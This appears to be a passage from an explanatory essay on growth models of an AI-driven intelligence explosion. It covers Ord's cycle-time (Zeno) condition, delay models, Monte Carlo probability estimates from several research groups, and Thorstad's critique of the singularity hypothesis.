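Trammell's ceiling limits how many researchers can usefully work at once. Ord instead considers what he calls the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes, from an AI system to the better system it helps build. In the equations used so far, this time is zero because any improvement in A immediately adds to the research workforce.

Treating feedback as continuous is often a harmless simplification. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the feedback gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, and a smooth curve describes it well. But a cycle of AI research can take months, and the approach to a singularity depends on what happens in arbitrarily short periods.

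Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive cycles, and let each cycle add some finite amount to A. Ord's theorem is that A has a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The cycle lengths add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in A add up to infinity.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many cycles can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the second condition fails, A can never exceed its starting level plus the total of all the gains. If both conditions hold, A can pass any given level in a finite number of cycles, and those cycles finish before the total time for all the cycles has elapsed. A therefore passes every finite level before then.

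Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose runner must complete infinitely many stages to finish a race. Three loops illustrate the condition, each with a first cycle of six months.

| Length of cycle n | Time for 10 cycles | Time for 100 cycles | Time for a million cycles | Singularity possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 6 months | 5 years | 50 years | 500,000 years | no |
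| 6/n months | 17.6 months | 31.1 months | 86.4 months | no |
| half the previous cycle | just under 12 months | just under 12 months | just under 12 months | yes, at month 12 |

The middle loop does not reach infinity in finite time, even though a million cycles fit into about seven years. Cycles 3 and 4 together take more than three months, as do cycles 5 to 8, cycles 9 to 16, and every later group with twice as many cycles as the one before. There are infinitely many such groups, so the total time is infinite.

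Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose A starts at 2 and squares itself in every six-month cycle. After five years it has 309 digits, and during the tenth cycle it doubles every eight or nine hours on average, but it is still finite at every date. In the halving loop, adding 1 to A in each cycle is enough to produce a singularity at month 12. If A starts at 1, it has reached only 14 an hour before the singularity.

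The squaring loop also shows why a shrinking doubling time is not enough for a singularity. The doubling time depends on both the length of a cycle and the size of its gain, so it can fall towards zero even if the cycles never get shorter.

Ord argues that once each research cycle takes time, growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite becomes the default rather than a narrow exception. It happens whenever the gains accelerate but the cycles can't shrink towards zero fast enough.

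### Computers that design faster computers

Solomonoff found a loop in 1985 that does meet both conditions. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AI systems run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, for a total of four years.

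Moravec later showed that machine speed doesn't have to grow exponentially with each generation to produce a singularity. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the cycles shrink as 1/n and there is no singularity. If it is n² times as fast, the cycle lengths add up to about 1.64 times the first one, or 3.3 years in Solomonoff's example. The borderline is slightly above n, at roughly n × log(n) × log(log(n)) and so on. In equations without delays, the same family of functions separates growth that reaches infinity in finite time from growth that doesn't.

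A singularity would not necessarily be prevented if ideas got harder to find. Each doubling of chip density has needed about 1.15 times as much research as the one before. If the same were true of doublings in speed, and λ were one, each of Solomonoff's cycles would take 57 per cent as long as the previous one instead of 50 per cent, and the singularity would come after 4.7 years instead of four.

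Manufacturing is a more serious obstacle, because a faster designer doesn't make a factory's machines run faster. Suppose producing each new generation of chips adds a year. The first cycle then takes three years, the second two, the third 18 months, and later ones approach one year. Computer speed eventually doubles once a year, which is faster than before but only exponential. Ord makes the same point about software that shortens its own training runs, an idea he takes from Eth and Davidson. He expects the time to train the next model to reach a lower limit at some point.

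### A fixed delay in the software loop

Li and colleagues prove a related result for the software loop. They suppose that an improvement joins the research workforce only after a deployment time D, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the current level of A:

rate of change of A(t) = c × A(t)^(1−β) × (k × A(t−D))^λ

Here k corresponds to the fixed stock of computers. This model has no finite-time singularity for any D above zero, even if r is far above 1.

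To see why, replace A by B = A^β. The equation becomes

rate of change of B(t) = constant × B(t−D)^r

During the first D months, the right-hand side depends only on values of B from before the start, which are known and finite, so B grows by a finite amount. During the next D months, the right-hand side depends on the values just found, which are also finite, and the same argument applies to every later period of D months.

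If r is above 1, growth is still faster than exponential. In the long run, log(A) grows by a factor of r in every period of length D. With r at 1.386 and a delay of three months, log(A) doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had become a thousand times as efficient would be about a million times as efficient 6.4 months later, and about a trillion times as efficient after another 6.4 months.

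The delay also slows growth long before then. In GovAI's example without a delay, software is 26 times as efficient after a year, and its efficiency reaches infinity in month 16.65. With a three-month delay, and assuming the software did not improve in the three months before the start, it is 4.8 times as efficient after a year and 13 times after 18 months. By then, the doubling time has fallen only to about 3.5 months.

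Past growth rates can't reveal this delay, so someone has to measure it separately. When research effort grows steadily, shifting the whole series back by three months leaves its growth rate unchanged, so estimates of r are the same whether the delay is a day or a year.

The theorem doesn't cover a loop in which some improvements take effect at once. A new prompt can be in use within seconds, and so can a better "scaffold", the program that gives an AI system its tools and instructions. Ord doubts that such short loops could cause an explosion on their own. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold may improve for a while, but with the same underlying model it would soon run out of useful changes. Strictly speaking, even a delay of seconds rules out reaching infinity in finite time.

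Running many projects side by side doesn't avoid the problem either. If every cycle takes at least a month, a project can't build on the results of another that began in the same month. Even if a company started a thousand projects and finished one every hour, each chain of improvements would grow by at most one link a month.

### How much a minimum cycle time matters

Any minimum cycle length, whether one second or one year, prevents A from reaching infinity in finite time. Hardly anyone expected A to reach infinity, so this is not much of a result by itself. The models are more useful for judging how far along the explosive path to trust the equation without delays. A reasonable rule is to distrust it once the doubling time is shorter than a cycle, because each cycle must then more than double A. The next table applies this rule to GovAI's values.

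| Length of a cycle | Doubling time falls to one cycle in | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | month 5.6 | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | month 12.9 | 47 times |
| 1 week | month 15.8 | 2,000 times |
| 1 day | month 16.5 | 300,000 times |

The forecast of a singularity in month 17 is of little use almost from the start if each research cycle takes three months, but it is a good guide until software has changed radically if each cycle takes a day. Progress could continue after the forecast stops being useful, but it could accelerate further only if each cycle produced larger gains.

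Ord thinks a minimum cycle time is a particularly likely way for an explosion to lose its shape. The loops he considers range from decades, for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, through months, for better training methods, to seconds, for scaffolds. Research could shorten many of them by a large factor, but probably none of them to nothing. If each cycle also improves A by a constant percentage, he expects this sequence:

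1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at today's pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the cycles get shorter, so the growth rate rises. Growth is super-exponential.
3. The cycles reach their minimum length, and A grows exponentially again at a much faster pace.
4. A approaches some upper limit and levels off.

Suppose the first automated cycle takes six months, each later one is 10 per cent shorter, and each cycle raises A by 50 per cent. If the cycles could keep shrinking indefinitely, A would become infinite in month 60. Now suppose no cycle can take less than half a month. The cycles reach that minimum after about 55 months, when A is 17,000 times its starting level. By then the doubling time has fallen from ten months to less than one, and it stays there. A hyperbola fitted in the fourth year would match the data well but wrongly predict that A would be infinite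 by the sixth.

Growth could stop before it reaches the highest intelligence that physics allows. Ord mentions the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and gaps in the training data as limits that a process might reach much sooner. If each cycle adds a constant amount to A instead of a constant percentage, A grows linearly in the third phase.

Ord stresses that these limits don't make automated research slow or safe. If AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, every year would still bring a decade of progress.

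### What laboratories could measure

Ord suggests governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. The useful figure would be the time from when a system starts doing research to when a successor it helped build starts doing research.

This is different from the pace of progress, which companies have begun to track. According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI plausibly caused the increase. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. But the pace could double because cycles are half as long or because each cycle achieves twice as much, and only shorter cycles would move the company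 towards meeting the Zeno condition.

It would also help to know what takes up the time in each cycle. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an AI agent ran a research programme for several weeks and spent about 90 per cent of that time training models or waiting in a queue for computers. An agent that thought infinitely fast would have shortened the programme by only about a tenth. More chips could remove the queue, but not all of the training time, because many steps depend on the result of an earlier one. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some important machine-learning problems likewise need more sequential computation, not just more parallel computation. Speeding up such work requires faster chips or shorter experiments. One programme is weak evidence, but a company could easily collect the same figures for thousands.

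To find the ceiling on parallel work, the point at which extra agents stop helping, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on a well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficiently. The group sizes have to span a wide range. Comparing 100 agents with 400 might be enough to estimate λ, but it would miss a ceiling at 10,000. The laboratory could then improve the agents' coordination tools and repeat the test to see how far the ceiling has moved.

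A check that needs fewer resources is to add each of NanoGPT's past improvements separately to the original program. If they work just as well that way, many researchers could have found them at the same time. If most of them help only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order, and a larger team would not have finished much sooner.

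## Putting a probability on explosive growth

All the conditions for an explosion depend on parameters that nobody knows exactly. A forecaster can give each parameter a range of values and work out how often a condition holds. The resulting probability depends heavily on which event the forecaster is trying to predict.

Someone can consistently give very different probabilities to a singularity in a growth model, 30 per cent annual growth in world output, and a tenfold speed-up in AI research. A model with r at 1.01 has a singularity, but nothing unusual happens in it for a very long time. World output can grow by 30 per cent a year without heading for a singularity, for example if machines do all the work while technology stands still. AI research could also become ten times as fast in one jump, when machines replace people, and then gradually slow down.

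The event's definition also needs a starting point and a deadline. We can't use the chance of an explosion within five years of full automation to predict when full automation will come, or whether it will.

### From ranges to a probability

Researchers usually estimate the probability of explosive growth with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain parameter, checks whether those values produce explosive growth, and repeats this many times. The estimate is the share of draws that do.

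Suppose, as an invented example, that r follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The threshold of 1 is half a standard deviation below the mean, so r is above it in 69 per cent of draws. Suppose also that bottlenecks have a 50 per cent chance of not binding, whatever the value of r. Both conditions then hold in 35 per cent of draws.

But the two conditions are probably not independent. If extra thinking helps research less than expected, r is lower and a shortage of computing power is more likely to bind. Suppose the chance that bottlenecks do not bind is 60 per cent when r is above 1 and 28 per cent when it is below. The overall chance that they do not bind is still 50 per cent, but both conditions now hold in 41 per cent of draws. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest results that any form of dependence could produce.

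| Mean of r | Standard deviation | r above 1 | Both conditions, if independent | Both conditions, any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 31% | 15% | 0–31% |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 50% | 25% | 0–50% |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 69% | 35% | 19–50% |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 84% | 42% | 34–50% |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 60% | 30% | 10–50% |

Doubling the standard deviation moves the chance that r is above 1 from 69 per cent towards 50 per cent. So a published probability near 50 per cent can simply mean that nobody knows r very well.

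The choice of evidence can matter even more than the mean or the spread. Li and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution (a bell curve for the logarithm of r) to Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision and found a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1. The same calculation with Ho and Whitfill's range for language models gives 97 per cent. For chess engines, an estimate of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15 gives about 13 per cent.

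### A simulation with two conditions

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assigns probability distributions to six inputs and samples from them 200,000 times. In its model, a singularity requires that r be above 1 (the efficiency condition) and that automation spread fast enough. The first condition holds in 56 per cent of samples, the second in 85 per cent, and both in 49 per cent.

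The 56 per cent figure can be reproduced from the median and spread of r. The median is 1.07 (efficiency growth of 0.92 a year divided by staff growth of 0.86). On a logarithmic scale, this is 0.067 above the threshold, and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The threshold is therefore 0.15 standard deviations below the centre of the distribution, and 56 per cent of a normal distribution lies above that point.

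The growth of research staff appears in both conditions, so a draw with slow staff growth makes both easier to meet. This correlation hardly matters, since both conditions hold in 49 per cent of draws and would hold in 48 per cent if they were independent. The paper draws the six inputs independently because they come from unrelated data, but the quantities themselves could be related. For example, a good idea about training might make AI systems both cheaper to run and able to do more tasks. Even so, the share of draws that meet both conditions has to lie between 41 and 56 per cent, because the automation condition holds in most draws.

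With 200,000 draws, the counting error is only about 0.1 percentage points, but this doesn't measure how accurate the inputs are. According to the paper, 49 per cent is only the share of draws that explode, using distributions that span the published evidence, and "is not the probability" of an explosion. The share rises from zero among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 per cent among the fifth with the fastest.

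### How fast and how far

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden simulate a different event. They ask how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would fit into one year after AI takes over all AI research. They define this starting point as when AI could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. The simulation assumes that the number of computers stays fixed.

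Each draw sets four numbers:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in the pace of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r when AI takes over | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Progress left before software reaches its limits | 6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| Doublings in the pace of progress when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The program then moves forward one doubling of software at a time. Each doubling lowers r by a fixed amount until r reaches zero at the limit, so any acceleration eventually ends and no draw reaches infinity.

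Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently supplied half of all AI progress, so a year with three years' worth of total progress needs six years' worth of software progress. The next table compares their results with a rough calculation that uses the same initial jump and limit but holds the pace constant in between.

| Event | Simulation | Constant pace after the jump |
|---|---|---|
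| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 10% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

The 57 per cent is therefore little more than the chance that the initial jump is at least sixfold. Someone who thinks r is below 1 could accept a similar probability. Only the more extreme, less likely events depend mainly on acceleration.

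Davidson and Houlden draw r and the effect of parallel labour independently, then calculate β from them. Although β is the more basic parameter, they are right to treat r as better known, because past growth rates are evidence about r. Suppose those rates imply that r is 2. If β stayed fixed at 0.15, drawing 0.6 for the effect of labour would give an r of 4, and drawing 0.15 would give an r of 1. Both contradict the evidence. Their distribution for r is still mostly a judgement.

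One variant starts the simulation earlier, with the speed-up building gradually over five years, a median r of 1.7 and more room for improvement. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises sharply, to 32 per cent, while the chance of three years' progress hardly changes, at 59 per cent.

### Estimates and judgements

Forethought has also published rough probabilities that each of three feedback loops would make progress accelerate after full automation. It gives 50 per cent for better software, 65 per cent for better chip designs and 80 per cent for AI and robots that build more chips. It gives about 75 per cent for software and chip design together, and about 90 per cent for all three. These figures leave out regulation and other human limits, so the overall probabilities are lower.

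The loops add to one another, so if either software or chip design is enough alone, the two together are also enough. If the two were independent, the pair would be enough at least 82 per cent of the time. Forethought's estimate is lower, at 75 per cent, because it expects that the loops would tend to fail together, for instance if extra intelligence doesn't help with research.

The 65 per cent probability for chip design clearly reflects more than an estimate of r. Forethought's central value for r is about 4, before a final downward adjustment. For a log-normal distribution around 4 to have only 65 per cent of its weight above 1, its 90 per cent range would have to run from about 0.01 to 1,500, which is implausibly wide. A better explanation is that Forethought doubts whether the model applies and has lowered the probability by judgement. That is sensible, but we can't use data on chips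 to determine whether 65 per cent is a better figure than 85.

Erdil and Besiroglu rely on judgement more openly. After weighing about a dozen arguments, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even by the end of this century. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 per cent, so recovery from a crash doesn't count. They advise against high confidence in this estimate, since several of the counterarguments are credible and it applies growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. They report that Davidson in 2021 tentatively put the chance this century at 30 per cent, assuming sufficiently advanced AI exists. The gap between the two estimates is larger than it looks, because theirs doesn't assume such AI exists. If the chance of such AI is 80 per cent, an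 even chance overall implies a 62.5 per cent chance once it exists.

The simulations also contain judgements, though they are harder to see. To get a median r of 1.2, Davidson and Houlden start from a measured value of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it because better training also makes systems more capable, then raise it to about 4 to include improvements made after training. They lower it in two steps, to 3 and then 1.7, because computing power is fixed, and finally to 1.2 because researchers will use up some of the easy ideas before full automation. The doubling is a compromise between evidence that suggests a factor of 1.7 and evidence that suggests 2.5. With everything else unchanged, a factor of 1.7 gives a 50 per cent chance that r starts above 1, and a factor of 2.5 gives 68 per cent.

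The other inputs are no more certain. When asked how much full automation would speed up overall AI progress, five AI researchers gave answers ranging from 2 to 20 times. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far software is from its limits by comparing AI training with human learning, then multiplying guesses about how much better than a human brain a learner could be. A commenter on the forum LessWrong worried that readers of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* would mistake its formal presentation for evidence. Davidson and Houlden themselves say that at most one significant figure deserves attention.

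*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* relies more on measurements, but combining them still required judgement. It pools four estimates of the annual rate of efficiency progress (1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09). The lowest counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, and it has very little weight in the pooled rate of 0.92. A simple average would be 0.79, which would put r at 0.92. With the same spread, the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition would fall from 56 to 43 per cent.

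| Source | Event | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | automation, then growth above 30% in a year, by 2100 | judgement of arguments | about even |
| Forethought | acceleration after full automation, no human limits | estimates of r, then judgement | 50% software, 90% all three loops |
| Davidson and Houlden | 10 years of AI progress in one year after full automation | simulation, mostly judged inputs | 18% |
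| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | singularity in a software model | simulation, mostly measured inputs | 49% of draws |
| Li and colleagues | r above 1 | one published range | 74% |

Averaging the last column would make no sense, because the rows describe different events. Davidson and colleagues' result of a singularity within six years doesn't belong in the table, because it comes from one scenario and has no probability attached.

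### Why the date stays uncertain

In the model of Li and colleagues, improvements arrive at random, and more often as A rises, so even someone who knew every parameter exactly could not predict the exact date of a singularity. The next table uses GovAI's example, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months and a singularity in month 16.65 if progress is smooth.

| Size of each improvement | Average date | 90% range | Chance within a year |
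|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | month 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | almost zero |
| 10% | month 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| doubling | month 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| tenfold | month 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

Many small random delays largely cancel out, but a few large ones don't. If progress depends on rare breakthroughs, the date of a singularity is very uncertain, and both early and late dates become more likely. Nobody has measured how large a typical improvement is.

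The uncertainty also shrinks only in proportion to the expected time remaining. If each improvement is a doubling, each wait is on average 76 per cent as long as the one before, so the process after any doubling is a faster copy of the whole. When the next doubling is expected to take one month, the singularity is 4.2 months away on average, with a 90 per cent range from 2.1 to 7.1 months.

A government that needs 12 months to respond and wants a 95 per cent chance of finishing before the singularity has to begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In this example the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so even a government that began immediately would have less than a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time.

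Uncertainty about the parameters adds a much longer tail. In the smooth model the wait is inversely proportional to λ − β, so it is very long when λ − β is close to zero. Suppose λ − β is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4, and software again starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months.

| λ − β | Probability | Wait | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1/2 | 16–32 months | 11 months |
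| 0.1 to 0.2 | 1/4 | 32–65 months | 11 months |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1/8 | 65–130 months | 11 months |
| each further halving | half as likely | twice as long | 11 months |

The rows continue forever, so the average wait is infinite, even though a singularity is certain and has a 50% chance of coming within 32 months. Li and colleagues prove that the average wait is infinite whenever values of λ − β just above zero have some probability. The average is then useless as a forecast, and the median wait or the probability of a singularity by a given date is better.

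With their distribution for computer vision, the median wait for a singularity is 17 months if r is above 1, with a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years. Including the cases where r is below 1, the chance of a singularity at any time is 74 per cent and the chance within five years is 63 per cent. In most of the cases where the singularity would take more than five years, growth would be steady for practical purposes, because limits on software would almost certainly take effect before such a slow acceleration got far.

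### How much evidence an explosion needs

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues against the claim that self-improving machines will keep getting more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they surpass us about as far as we surpass mice. He considers sustained accelerating growth an extraordinary claim, meaning one that is improbable before we look at the specific evidence for it, and argues that it therefore needs extraordinary evidence.

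The prior matters a lot when the evidence is moderate. Evidence that is ten times more likely to appear if an explosion is coming than if it isn't raises a prior of 1 per cent to only 9 per cent, but a prior of 20 per cent to 71 per cent. Thorstad doesn't give a number for his prior. He gives four further reasons for doubt: ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can halt growth, physical resources run out, and exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains on many tasks.

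Thorstad's best point is against the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in the machines they could design. Thorstad replies that this example comes from a single point early in the history of computing, when easy ideas were plentiful, so it can't show that improvements will stay large through many rounds of redesign. The same objection applies to estimates of r, which are averages over a limited period.

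His other reasons are weaker against the growth models than against Chalmers. In the models, β already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, and r can be about 5 even when research productivity falls 18-fold, as happened with chips. The evidence for linear gains includes chess ratings, which are on a logarithmic scale, so exponential gains look linear. Anyone who calculates a probability from β and the elasticity of substitution, then lowers it because ideas get harder to find and bottlenecks exist, counts the same doubts twice.

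A growth model therefore meets part of the burden of proof that Thorstad describes. It shows that an explosion doesn't require a new law of growth, since the equation that fits steady growth with human researchers also produces accelerating growth with automated researchers if r is above 1. But someone still has to show that r is above 1, that machines can do every essential task, and that r stays high enough as technology improves.

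The size of that remaining burden depends on the event. With GovAI's values, research becomes ten times as fast once software is about 370 times as efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled every 8.4 months from 2012 to 2023, a rise of about 50,000-fold. On that estimate, a tenfold speed-up would require the historical pattern to hold over a smaller range than researchers have already covered, although they covered it with rapidly growing computing power. With λ − β at 0.18, which Davidson and Houlden consider roughly typical of an explosion, the same speed-up requires a 360,000-fold improvement, somewhat beyond that range. A singularity requires the pattern to hold indefinitely, which no historical record could support.

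Thorstad is therefore right to demand much stronger evidence for unlimited growth than for a large, temporary acceleration. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar position after reviewing the philosophical criticisms. It considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

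The probability also depends on whether the equation has the right form. Ord proved that growth can't reach infinity in finite time if research cycles have a minimum length. Someone who is sure there is a minimum should give a literal singularity a probability of zero, whatever they believe about r, but may still think a tenfold speed-up likely. Doubt about the equation lowers the simulated probability less for events that don't require infinite growth. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the equation holds far enough for such an event to happen, and a simulation gives the event a 49 per cent chance if it does. If the event has a 10 per cent chance when the equation fails, its overall probability is 33 per cent. Neither of the two simulations includes this adjustment.
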